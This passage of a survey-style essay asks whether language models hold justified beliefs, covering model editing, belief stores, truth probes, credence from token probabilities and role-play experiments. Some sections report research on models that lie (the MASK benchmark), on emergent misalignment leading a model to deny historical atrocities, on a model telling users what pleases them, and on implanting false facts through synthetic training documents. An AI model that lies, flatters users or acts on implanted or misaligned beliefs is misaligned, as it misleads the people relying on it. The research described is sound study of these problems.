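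Researchers have looked for ways to change a particular fact that use less computation. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method that alters the weights in one layer of a model so that, for example, it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In early tests, such changes spread poorly to related answers. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues built a test with 5,000 edits. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model's answers should also identify him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp, Johnny Depp's daughter. The editing methods often failed to change these related answers. Stating the new fact in the model's input, without changing any weights, worked best.

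Even the edited answer appears less reliable than earlier tests implied. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found that editing methods succeeded on only 38.5% of questions under realistic conditions, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. Many earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words as it produced each part of the answer, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest.

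*PropMEND* (2025) trained a second network to modify the edit so that the model would also correctly answer questions about the new fact's consequences. This almost doubled accuracy on difficult questions that required combining the new fact with others, but the advantage was much smaller for kinds of facts and people absent from the second network's training data. The method appears to have learned partly how certain facts are related, without giving the model a general way to find whatever depends on a changed fact.

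A model's lack of a justification record may not explain why edits fail to spread, because a record wouldn't necessarily make the related answers change. A model may have learned from separate sets of documents that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that it stands near the Seine and that Parisians opposed its construction. A truth maintenance system with the same sources would give each statement its own justification, so withdrawing the first would leave the others in place. The system could, however, trace the contradiction once the program had flagged that a tower in Rome can't stand near the Seine.

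An edit also differs from withdrawing a source, because it changes the answer without giving the model any reason for the change. Peter Hase and colleagues note in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that it's often unclear how much else a rational believer should change after accepting an isolated new fact. So they built an artificial data set on which an ideal Bayesian reasoner supplies the right answers, and edited models fell short of that standard too. Developers can also implant a fact by training a model on many documents that take it for granted, which gives the model more to connect the fact with.

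Changing the input avoids some of these problems. If a model answers from a document and someone then removes it, the parameters retain nothing from the document. The model's next answer can't depend on a fact from the document unless that fact was also in its training text or remains in the earlier conversation. This resembles how de Kleer's system can move from one set of assumptions to another without undoing its previous work.

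### Adding a store of beliefs

Researchers can also give a model the kind of record it lacks. In 2021 Nora Kassner and colleagues introduced BeliefBank, a system that stores a language model's answers to simple questions, mostly about animals and plants, along with the model's confidence in each answer. People supply rules that link the answers, such as that a bird isn't a fish. If the model has answered that a swallow is both a bird and a fish, a separate program looks for the set of changes that breaks the fewest rules and overturns the least confident answers. The system can also include relevant stored answers in later questions to the model. Together these steps made the answers more consistent and accurate.

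BeliefBank is closer to Harman's picture than to Doyle's. It checks how well answers fit together but doesn't record why the model gave them. If the model believed that swallows are birds because of a bad source, BeliefBank would have no record linking the answer to that source.

*Language Models with Rationality* (2023), by many of the same researchers, describes a successor that does record which statements support which. The system prompts the model for statements that would support or contradict each possible answer, then for statements that would support those, and links them in a network. A separate program then removes as many contradictions as it can. This raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points but did not improve the accuracy of the final answers. Making beliefs more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, because a program can also resolve a contradiction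 by rejecting a true belief.

More recent stores hold memories for AI agents between conversations. *Zep* (2025) describes one that extracts facts from conversations, links each fact to the conversation it came from, and records when the fact was true. If a user says in March that she works in Bern and in June that she has moved to Basel, the system marks the first fact as no longer valid but keeps it. If a source turns out to be unreliable, the links can be used to find every fact that came from it. Finding the conclusions that an agent later drew from those facts would also require links between facts, as in Doyle's system.

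A store of this kind gives the combined system a record, but the language model inside it may still answer from its parameters after the store has changed. The record then no longer describes what the answer is based on. Researchers could test this by changing an entry and checking whether the answer changes.

### Sources and proofs outside the model

When a model cites sources, the record is partly outside the system. A user can open the page that a model cites for Lindt's birthday, see whether it gives the date, and find out later whether the newspaper has withdrawn it. For the user, this may be better than a record in the model, because she doesn't have to trust the model's account of its own reasons. But a citation records the basis of an answer only if the model used the source to produce it. A model might produce a date from its parameters and then search for a page that agrees. The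 page would still support the date and justify the user in believing it, but withdrawing the page wouldn't necessarily change the model's later answers.

A machine-checked proof is a much more complete record. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but his proof relies on a large body of earlier work that few readers could check in full. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026.

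In such a proof, every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier steps by rules that a program can check. Lean, a widely used proof-checking language, has a command that lists the axioms a theorem ultimately depends on. If the author has left a gap to fill later, it appears in the list as an extra assumption. The list is much like one of de Kleer's labels, and mathematicians who came to doubt an axiom could use such lists to find every theorem whose proof used it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches Fermat's theorem, since the program confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement.

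The models that wrote the proof need not have changed as a result. If asked in a new conversation whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, such a model would probably answer yes because the claim appears thousands of times in its training text. Earlier models gave the same answer for the same reason before the checked proof existed. The model's answer would rest on the proof only if someone gave it the proof or the checker's result.

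## What would it take for a predictor to believe something?

So far we have assumed that predictors have something like beliefs. If they don't, an answer based on nothing better than repetition isn't an unjustified belief, because it doesn't express a belief. Whether predictors have beliefs depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Three theories of belief

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right role in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), collect the conditions these theories place on a representation. The state should carry information about the world and affect what the system does. Fodor added that its effects should resemble ordinary reasoning. For example, someone who believes that the shop closes at six and that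 it is now seven tends to conclude that the shop is shut. Some theories also require the states to mirror the structure of what they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Others require that evolution or a similar process selected the state for the information it carries.

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies. In Eric Schwitzgebel's version, someone believes there is milk in the fridge if they fit the usual profile of such a believer closely enough. That profile includes saying so if asked, going to the fridge for milk, deciding not to buy more, and feeling surprised to find none. No single tendency is essential, and there are cases in between. A driver who says the bridge is closed but heads for it every morning neither clearly believes nor clearly fails to believe that it is closed.

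Interpretationists, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour. Beliefs and desires have to be ascribed together, because opening an umbrella suggests a belief that it is raining only in someone who wants to stay dry. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use a test from Dennett, under which a system really has beliefs if ascribing them gives efficient and accurate predictions that descriptions of its physical workings or its design can't match. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have also applied interpretationism to ChatGPT.

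### A thermostat, a classifier and a language model

A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The strip's shape carries information about the temperature, but its only effect is to control the heating. It doesn't combine with anything else, the way a belief that the room was cold could combine with a belief that someone had left a window open. A dispositionalist would find one tendency in the thermostat, compared with dozens in a person who believes the room is cold.

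Interpretationists can attribute beliefs to more systems. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that even a thermostat can have beliefs, and Dennett thought that no sharp line separates thermostats from systems that really represent the world. But the thermostat seems to fail the test Keeling and Street use, because "the metal strip closes the switch below 18 degrees" predicts everything that "it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer" predicts, and is just as simple.

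The tumour classifier adds up its weighted measurements. The total carries a good deal of information about whether the sample is malignant, and training selected the weights for this purpose. But the total only produces a verdict, and as we saw, the classifier can't draw any further conclusion from that verdict. Ascribing beliefs to the classifier doesn't help to predict it either. If we assume that it believes the truth about every sample, we will predict about 95% of its verdicts, but with the formula we can predict all of them, including the mistakes, from ten numbers.

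None of the theories gives such an easy answer for a language model. A model that says Clara Lindt was born in 1920 can also work out her age in 1950, deny that she was born in 1922 and write a notice for her centenary. It therefore has many of the tendencies of someone who believes she was born in 1920, though it's unclear whether anything in the model corresponds to surprise. Nobody can predict its replies by working through billions of parameters by hand, but assuming that it knows the date and is trying to answer the question often predicts them well.

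Goldstein and Levinstein find further evidence in agents that write software. These agents divide a task into parts, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. If we suppose that an agent believes the error is in a certain file, we can better predict which file it will open next. Goldstein and Levinstein also list reasons for doubt, including that users set the agent's goals and that each session starts without memories of earlier ones. Neither seems decisive, because an employee following someone else's instructions still has beliefs about how to carry them out, and some agents now keep memories between sessions.

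Unstable answers count against ascribing beliefs to a model. If a slight rewording changes its answer, the model lacks a steady pattern of tendencies, and an interpreter who ascribed a belief from the first answer would mispredict the second. An internal state that guided only one of the answers would hardly play the role of a belief. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has stable beliefs but says whatever will please the user. This second reply needs independent support, since otherwise one could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

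A model's answers are more stable on some subjects than on others. A model that gives Einstein's birthday correctly however the user words the question has the required stability on that point. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it's hard to see which of them it could have believed. It may therefore have no belief about this obscure birthday, rather than an unjustified one, even if it does believe that Einstein was born on 14 March.

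### "It only predicts text"

The most common objection is that language models don't believe anything because they only predict the next word. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without grasping their meaning. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) separate two arguments that start from this premise. One is that prediction already explains the model's output, so there is no need to attribute beliefs to it. The other is that a system that was trained this way, or that works this way, couldn't have beliefs.

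The argument that beliefs are superfluous assumes that explaining an output as a statistical prediction competes with explaining it by a belief. In people, the corresponding explanations don't obviously compete. A neuroscientist could explain why a student's arm went up by describing nerve signals, and it would still be true that the student raised it because she wanted to ask a question. Predicting text can also involve reasoning. To predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it helps to be able to draw the conclusion.

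The argument also needs the premise that prediction is the better explanation. That explanation is simpler, but as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, it fits any answer the model might give. It doesn't help anyone foresee which questions the model will get right.

Critics have a stronger argument when they propose a specific alternative to belief that predicts different behavior. For example, a model might say "14 March" only because it has stored those words as the continuation of "Einstein's birthday is". If so, it might fail when asked which physicist was born on 14 March. Researchers have found failures of this kind, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer questions that require "B is A".

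A system trained on prediction can go beyond memorising its examples. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the network memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. With much more training, it developed a general method that amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and rotating, and it could then solve new sums. The task was the same throughout, so knowing a system's task doesn't tell us whether it is memorising or using a general method.

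### Contact with the world, and mimicry

The argument that language models couldn't have beliefs depends on a claim about what belief requires. Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated one such claim in 2020 with a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' messages without ever seeing the things they mention. Bender and Koller say that when one islander invents a catapult and writes about it, the octopus can't know what "catapult" refers to.

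Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they suggest that a clever enough one could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists infer things too small to see. A critic who denies this has to say that beliefs about catapults require more direct contact with catapults. That seems too strong, because people have beliefs about ancient Rome, which they know only through texts and remains. A more careful critic could say that people understand those texts because they have seen other buildings and soldiers. This objection is plausible, but it is weaker against models that also train on images and audio.

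In his 2026 paper on generative AI, Pritchard objects that such systems mimic what people say without understanding it, and so have no beliefs. Belief plausibly does require understanding. Someone who recites a French sentence phonetically, without speaking French, doesn't thereby believe it. But the objection also depends on the premise that a system trained to imitate people can't come to understand anything, and this is the premise that needs defending.

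Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this kind of inference confuses what a process rewards with how the resulting system achieves it. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for having offspring, not for believing truths, but tracking the truth about predators and food helped them have offspring. Similarly, learning some physics would help anyone who had to imitate a physicist's answers to new questions. Pritchard could reply that real understanding also requires something such as caring whether one's answers are true. He would then need to show that belief requires this too. A dog can believe its owner is home, and it isn't obvious that the dog cares about truth.

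### Strange mistakes

Critics also cite errors that no one with the relevant beliefs should make. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the user changed the story so that the mother died in the crash.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a well-known human error. People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah's ark. We still think they have beliefs about Noah. Other errors come from the form of the input and are more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. For example, models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few chunks rather than as separate letters.

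The critic therefore has to show that a mistake comes from the lack of a belief and not from something that interferes with using it. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that enough mistakes of the right kind could show this. A prior question is how closely a belief must resemble a human one. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, language models may have no beliefs, but if it only tends to accompany belief in humans, its absence doesn't matter.

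They themselves hold that people's readiness to ascribe beliefs to language models is some reason to think that some of these ascriptions are right, though other evidence could defeat it. They apply this only to states that don't demand much, such as belief on Fodor's theory, and not to consciousness. A model might have a lean kind of belief even if human belief involves more, provided that the lean kind really is a kind of belief and doesn't just share the name. What the models can do is better evidence than popular opinion, which adds little because people also confided in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s.

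### Four conditions for a belief-like state

If beliefs are internal states, researchers can look for them directly. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is more promising than relying on behaviour. Economists can measure how confident people are by offering them bets, but a language model has no use for the winnings. Researchers can, however, see and change every number inside the model. A common method is to train a probe, a separate program that tries to determine from some of the model's internal values whether the model treats a sentence as true.

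Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that such a state should meet, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that most of the sentences the state marks as true are true, on subjects where the model should know the facts. Suppose a probe were as likely to read "true" for "Penguins can fly" as for "Paris is in France", yet the model answered questions about both correctly. The state the probe was reading couldn't explain the model's success. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model trained on carefully chosen lies could be reasonable and wrong about everything, like Renée with her demon. They preferred accuracy because it's easier to test. But accuracy can't be enough, because on settled facts a state that marked what most people believe would look just like one that marked what is true.

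*Coherence* requires the markings to be consistent with one another, even when the wording changes. A state would fail if it marked both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, and the states found by some early probes tended to fail in this way. A state that marks two sentences as true should also mark the sentence that joins them with "and" as true. But requiring perfect coherence would be too strict. Fierro and colleagues found that the model Llama-3 answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. Many people would give the same answers and still believe that platypuses are mammals.

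*Uniformity* requires that the same kind of state mark truth in every subject. A model would fail this condition if a probe that worked for the locations of cities didn't work for plants or numbers. This condition is the least convincing as a test of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein admit they include it partly for the convenience of researchers, who want to use a probe on questions whose answers they don't know. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject would be hard to interpret, but it might still have beliefs.

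*Use* requires that the state affect what the model does in the way a belief would. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, and researchers then change the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model still recommends the umbrella for the same reason, the state wasn't functioning as a belief. This is the most important condition, because a system can contain information it doesn't use. It's also hard to test, because a belief's effect depends on the system's other goals. An honest adviser and a dishonest one could share a belief about umbrellas and give opposite advice.

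The tumour classifier's total is accurate and determines its verdict, but the classifier can't use it to form combinations such as "this sample is malignant and the last one was benign". Under these conditions, the total is at most part of a belief. Experiments are needed to determine how well the states inside language models meet the same conditions.

### Is a next-word probability a credence?

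A credence is about a proposition, such as that Einstein was born on 14 March, whereas a language model's next-token probabilities are about tokens. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) explain that it is therefore a mistake to read these probabilities as the model's credences. Deriving credences from them requires a principle that links the two.

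Suppose someone asks a model whether Einstein was born on 14 March, and it gives the next token these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "Correct", "Indeed" and other ways of saying yes | 0.15 |
| "No" and other ways of saying no | 0.05 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Anything else | 0.08 |

The simplest principle takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.60. But "Correct" would have been the same answer, so it seems better to add up all the ways of saying yes, which gives 0.75. That figure is still too low if some of the remaining probability went to irrelevant words like "triangle". We could correct for this by counting only the ways of saying yes and no:

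$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.05} \approx 0.94$$

Keeling and Street reject this principle too, because it leaves out the answer "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 0.12 chance of saying "Probably" with a 0.75 chance of saying yes into one degree of confidence. Even if there were, rewording the question as "Is it true that Einstein was born on 14 March?" could change these probabilities, although the proposition is the same.

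The probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature, which makes the output more or less predictable. The model calculates a score $x_k$ for each token and converts it into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options and "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 when $T$ is 1, lowering $T$ to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.9, and raising $T$ to 2 lowers it to about 0.63. If the model has a degree of confidence, that confidence presumably doesn't change when a user adjusts the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, as the least arbitrary choice.

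Researchers have other ways to measure a model's confidence. They can ask it for a percentage, but the figure it gives depends partly on chance. They can also ask the same question 100 times and count the answers. Keeling and Street think this could work under the right settings, but they think nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it. In people it often doesn't. Someone who is 60% confident that a film won an Oscar, if asked 100 times to answer yes or no, will say yes every time rather than 60 times.

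Good calibration wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model could produce calibrated figures by imitating a well-calibrated person.

The tumour classifier avoids part of this problem. Training compared its output directly with diagnoses, so 0.96 clearly concerns whether the sample is malignant. But it's still unclear whether the number is the classifier's degree of confidence or, like a thermometer's reading, only something people can use to set their own confidence.

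### Which thing would have the belief?

An actor playing Macbeth can say he sees a dagger without believing there is one. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of chatbots in terms of role play, which suggests another objection to the idea that language models have beliefs. Perhaps the beliefs that help us predict a chatbot belong only to a character, and characters don't really believe anything. But actors have beliefs of their own, so the objection leaves open whether the model playing the character does too.

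A predictor's trained weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so they could hold something like the standing beliefs that people keep while asleep. But nothing a user says changes the weights, which is a problem if a belief must be open to revision. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can respond to new evidence within a conversation, using the temporary values it computes. The model might then have beliefs that are active during the conversation, even if what its weights store doesn't count as belief.

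Another candidate for the believer is a single conversation. If each conversation is a separate believer, a model that defends opposite views in two of them hasn't contradicted itself. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that nothing lasts through a conversation except its text, since a data centre in Vancouver may produce one reply and another in Virginia the next. He concludes that the lasting companion people seem to be talking to is an illusion. This matters less for belief than for friendship with a chatbot, because a state that lasted for only one reply could still represent something as true and have a good or bad basis.

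Keeling and Street defend the view that the character is the believer. They start with two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict Roberta's next line from the queen's desire to keep order at court. But the queen isn't an extra mind, because Roberta's own beliefs and desires, including her beliefs about the queen, explain just as much. Her beliefs and desires also explain what happens when she stops playing to argue about the rules.

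Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta. Outside the usual dialogue format, the underlying model tends to continue text in ways that beliefs and desires don't help to explain. We therefore predict the chatbot's replies best by ascribing beliefs to the character, and on Dennett's view that is enough for the character to have them. Keeling and Street contrast the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways who each imagined a personality for the ball would have no reason to agree, whereas two users can test their predictions about a chatbot against its replies.

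The argument needs both interpretationism and the premise that there is no player behind the role, and the second is doubtful. Suppose a user asks a model to speak as a doctor in 1800, and it gives bad air as the cause of malaria. When the user ends the role-play, it names a parasite instead. The easiest way to predict both answers is to suppose that something has information about the parasite and about what doctors once thought, and that something sounds rather like Roberta. If researchers found an internal state that marked the parasite as the true cause whichever character was speaking, they would have good reason to ascribe the belief to the model.

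*Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) gives a different reason for denying that the character has beliefs. On this view, the helpful assistant is a fictional character that the model generates. Talking about what the character believes is a good way to predict the text, as it is with a character in a novel, but this doesn't require supposing that the model has those beliefs. Researchers should therefore distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters.

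The choice of believer also affects what could justify the belief. If the believer is the set of weights, its evidence never includes a document that a user supplies. If the believer exists only in the conversation, it has the document as evidence but was never exposed to the training texts. A theory on which justification depends on a belief's history would then have to count training as part of that history, even though training happened before the believer existed.

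### What researchers accept as knowledge

Knowledge is usually thought to require belief, so opinions about whether language models know things give some idea of how researchers see the question. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, though some may have been thinking of animals. They disagreed more about language models:

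| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

Different ideas of knowledge may explain part of the gap. When asked to rate definitions, 52% of the computer scientists agreed that knowledge is true belief, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed. Both groups were more favourable to the traditional definition, justified true belief, which 57% of the computer scientists and 47% of the philosophers accepted. The philosophers' most popular definition, accepted by 62% of them and 57% of the computer scientists, was that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, which involves aiming at the truth. Anyone who holds this view and agrees with Pritchard that language models are indifferent to truth has a reason to deny that the models know anything,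 however accurate they become.

The groups were small, with about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, and the answers about "now" concern the models of 2024. But the share of philosophers answering "no" fell by 21 percentage points when the question changed from what models know to what they could know. So at least a fifth of the philosophers denied that the models of the time had knowledge but did not rule it out for language models in general.

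## What do experiments show about belief in language models?

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour. If they are right, researchers can look for belief by trying to predict behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026) tried this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They represented a model's degree of belief about a case by a single hidden number, then checked how well that number predicted the model's answers to differently worded questions.

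### One number behind sixteen answers

The models answered questions about whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model answered 16 prompts about every case.

In three prompts, the model had to say how likely the claim was, once as a number, once on a verbal scale and once by choosing between ranges. In the other 13, it had to make a yes-or-no decision. For the medical cases, one of these 13 was just the question of whether to screen the patient. Four included a rule to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least a set threshold (33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%). Four specified how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one, and four offered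 bets at odds matching the thresholds. For example, a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise breaks even at a probability of 20%, so anyone who follows the 20% rule should also accept the bet in the same cases.

The hidden number $z$ runs from 0 to 1. For each yes-or-no prompt $j$, the statistical model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

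The slope $\beta_j$ must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The slope and $\alpha_j$ together set the tipping point, the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. If the tipping point is 0.2 and the slope is 3, the chance of a "yes" is about 8% when $z$ is 0.1 and 83% when $z$ is 0.3.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the slopes and tipping points from one set of cases and tested the predictions on another. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three answers about likelihood to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and $z$ accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weak models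 scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

For the best models, the formula also made good predictions in conditions that were not used to estimate it. When Smolin and Wilder estimated it from two of the three kinds of case, or from two of the three ways of framing a decision, it still accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation in the third. Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent rule, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model.

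This approach avoids having to decide which of a model's outputs is its credence. A stated percentage is one of 16 imperfect measurements of $z$, though for the best models it is a good one. On its own, it gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers.

The researchers also examined whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. They had two models write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases of each kind, and asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Answers given after one line of reasoning helped predict answers given after another, but usually less well than they predicted other answers given after the same line. This suggests that conversations with the same model start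 from similar beliefs and can then diverge.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. If someone connected the tumour classifier's output to 13 thresholds, one number would predict all 13 decisions perfectly, but the classifier wouldn't seem any closer to having beliefs. An interpretationist can reply that nobody can predict a language model from its formula, as we can with the classifier, and that nobody built the language models to pass one number to these 16 prompts. But all the prompts about a case concern the same event, so the results don't show that $z$ combines with other beliefs to produce new conclusions, as dispositionalists and representationalists would expect of a belief.

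The results also don't show whether any beliefs a model holds are justified. A model that wrongly treated old age as protective against kidney disease could still give 16 perfectly coherent answers about every patient.

Other evidence links coherence to capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie, which requires first establishing what they believe. It found that larger models more often gave consistent answers when researchers asked about the same belief in different ways.

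### Reading "true" and "false" from internal states

Representationalists would want to find the belief inside the model. Researchers look for it with probes, which are themselves small statistical predictors. They give the model hundreds of true and false statements, such as that China is bigger than the Vatican, and record the values that one of its layers computes at the end of each statement. They then fit the probe, a formula like the tumour classifier's that uses thousands of these values instead of nine measurements and outputs "true" or "false" instead of a diagnosis. The probe never receives the statements themselves, so if it labels new ones correctly, the internal values must carry information about truth, or about something correlated with it.

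A probe can rely on the wrong cue. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on affirmative statements in 2023, and Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these probes failed on negated ones, as Friedman and Duede (2026) recount in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. For instance, a probe that had only learned how closely "Paris" and "France" go together would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

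Bürger and colleagues later proposed an explanation. They found that truth affects a model's internal values along two directions, one of which reverses when the statement is negative:

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $h$ is the list of internal values and $\mu$ is their average. The number $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If all the training statements are affirmative, $p$ is always 1, so the data can't be used to separate the general direction $t_G$ from the reversible direction $t_P$. A probe that relies mainly on $t_P$ will then misclassify negated statements. Training on both kinds of statement allows a probe to pick out $t_G$.

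Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported more encouraging results in 2024. According to their paper, large enough models have a truth direction that works across different sets of statements, and researchers can make a model treat a false statement as true by changing its internal values. This is some evidence that the model uses the state as well as containing it, and use was the most important of the four conditions for a belief-like state. Goldstein and Levinstein, however, consider the evidence about use unclear.

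Friedman and Duede share the worry that a probe may be tracking what people widely believe instead of what is true. They add that the result depends on the concepts researchers bring to the experiment. Networks trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello contain information about the state of the board, but probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers described the board in terms of black and white or of "mine" and "yours". Even a perfect truth probe would show only that the model marks a statement as true. Justification depends on what led the model to do so, which the probe wouldn't show.

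### When a model plays a character

Earlier we imagined a model playing a doctor in 1800. It blames malaria on bad air, but an internal state still marks the parasite as the true cause. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looked for such states, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers used 15 characters, ten of them historical people and the rest general types from past eras. For each character, they generated 120 false claims that the character would have accepted and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a substance called the aether carries light waves, but not that the Sun goes round the Earth. Because all the claims are false, this comparison separates what the character would say from what is true.

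Sturgeon and colleagues used four methods to make the model take on each character. The two simplest were describing the character in the prompt and giving the model a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers. The third was training it on 300 answers in the character's voice. The most thorough method, Open Character Training, trained the model to prefer the character's answers to its own and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

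For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Here the examples were bad medical advice. The claims in this part of the experiment included denials of historical atrocities.

They scaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true statement scored 1. They also had the model assert each claim, then challenged it with the words "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a further test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

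| Training | Shift in probe score towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the last one concerns different claims and its probe score covers only those about historical atrocities. Still, the first row suggests that a model can play a character without adopting the character's beliefs. After training on the 300 answers, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but its internal states hardly changed. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model asserts as Darwin that the aether carries light. When challenged, it withdraws the claim but stays in character, replying that he is no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. When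 challenged on true claims that the character would have accepted, the model stood by them 65% of the time, so it wasn't simply withdrawing whatever was challenged.

This is evidence that there is a player behind the role, which Keeling and Street denied. But Open Character Training made the model much more committed to the character's errors. It also made the model deny modern truths about 38 percentage points more often than the original model did. With enough training, the character's beliefs may start to become the model's own.

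Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may partly track how coherent or likely a statement is. After the lighter training, the characters' mistaken beliefs scored 0.43 on average. Training had raised that score by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average for false statements. This may be because old errors are often plausible and appear in many books. In Llama, a probe trained on plain sentences worked in conversations only at deeper layers, and did no better than chance at some shallower ones.

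The misaligned model is the most relevant to justification. Training on bad medical advice moved its internal states towards denying a historical atrocity, although the advice has no bearing on whether the atrocity took place. If the model believes the denials, it has no evidence for them, and the process that produced the belief does not tend to produce true beliefs about history. Neither evidentialists nor reliabilists would count such a belief as justified, however firmly the model defends it.

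### How deeply can training implant a fact?

Developers can also try to change a model's beliefs on purpose. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible reports of recent events, some were subtle technical errors (for example, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air), and some were blatant errors (for example, that gravity follows an inverse cube law).

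Researchers compared three ways to make a model treat a false fact as true. In the first, they put the most convincing description of the fact that they could find into the prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, changed selected weights directly. In the third, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

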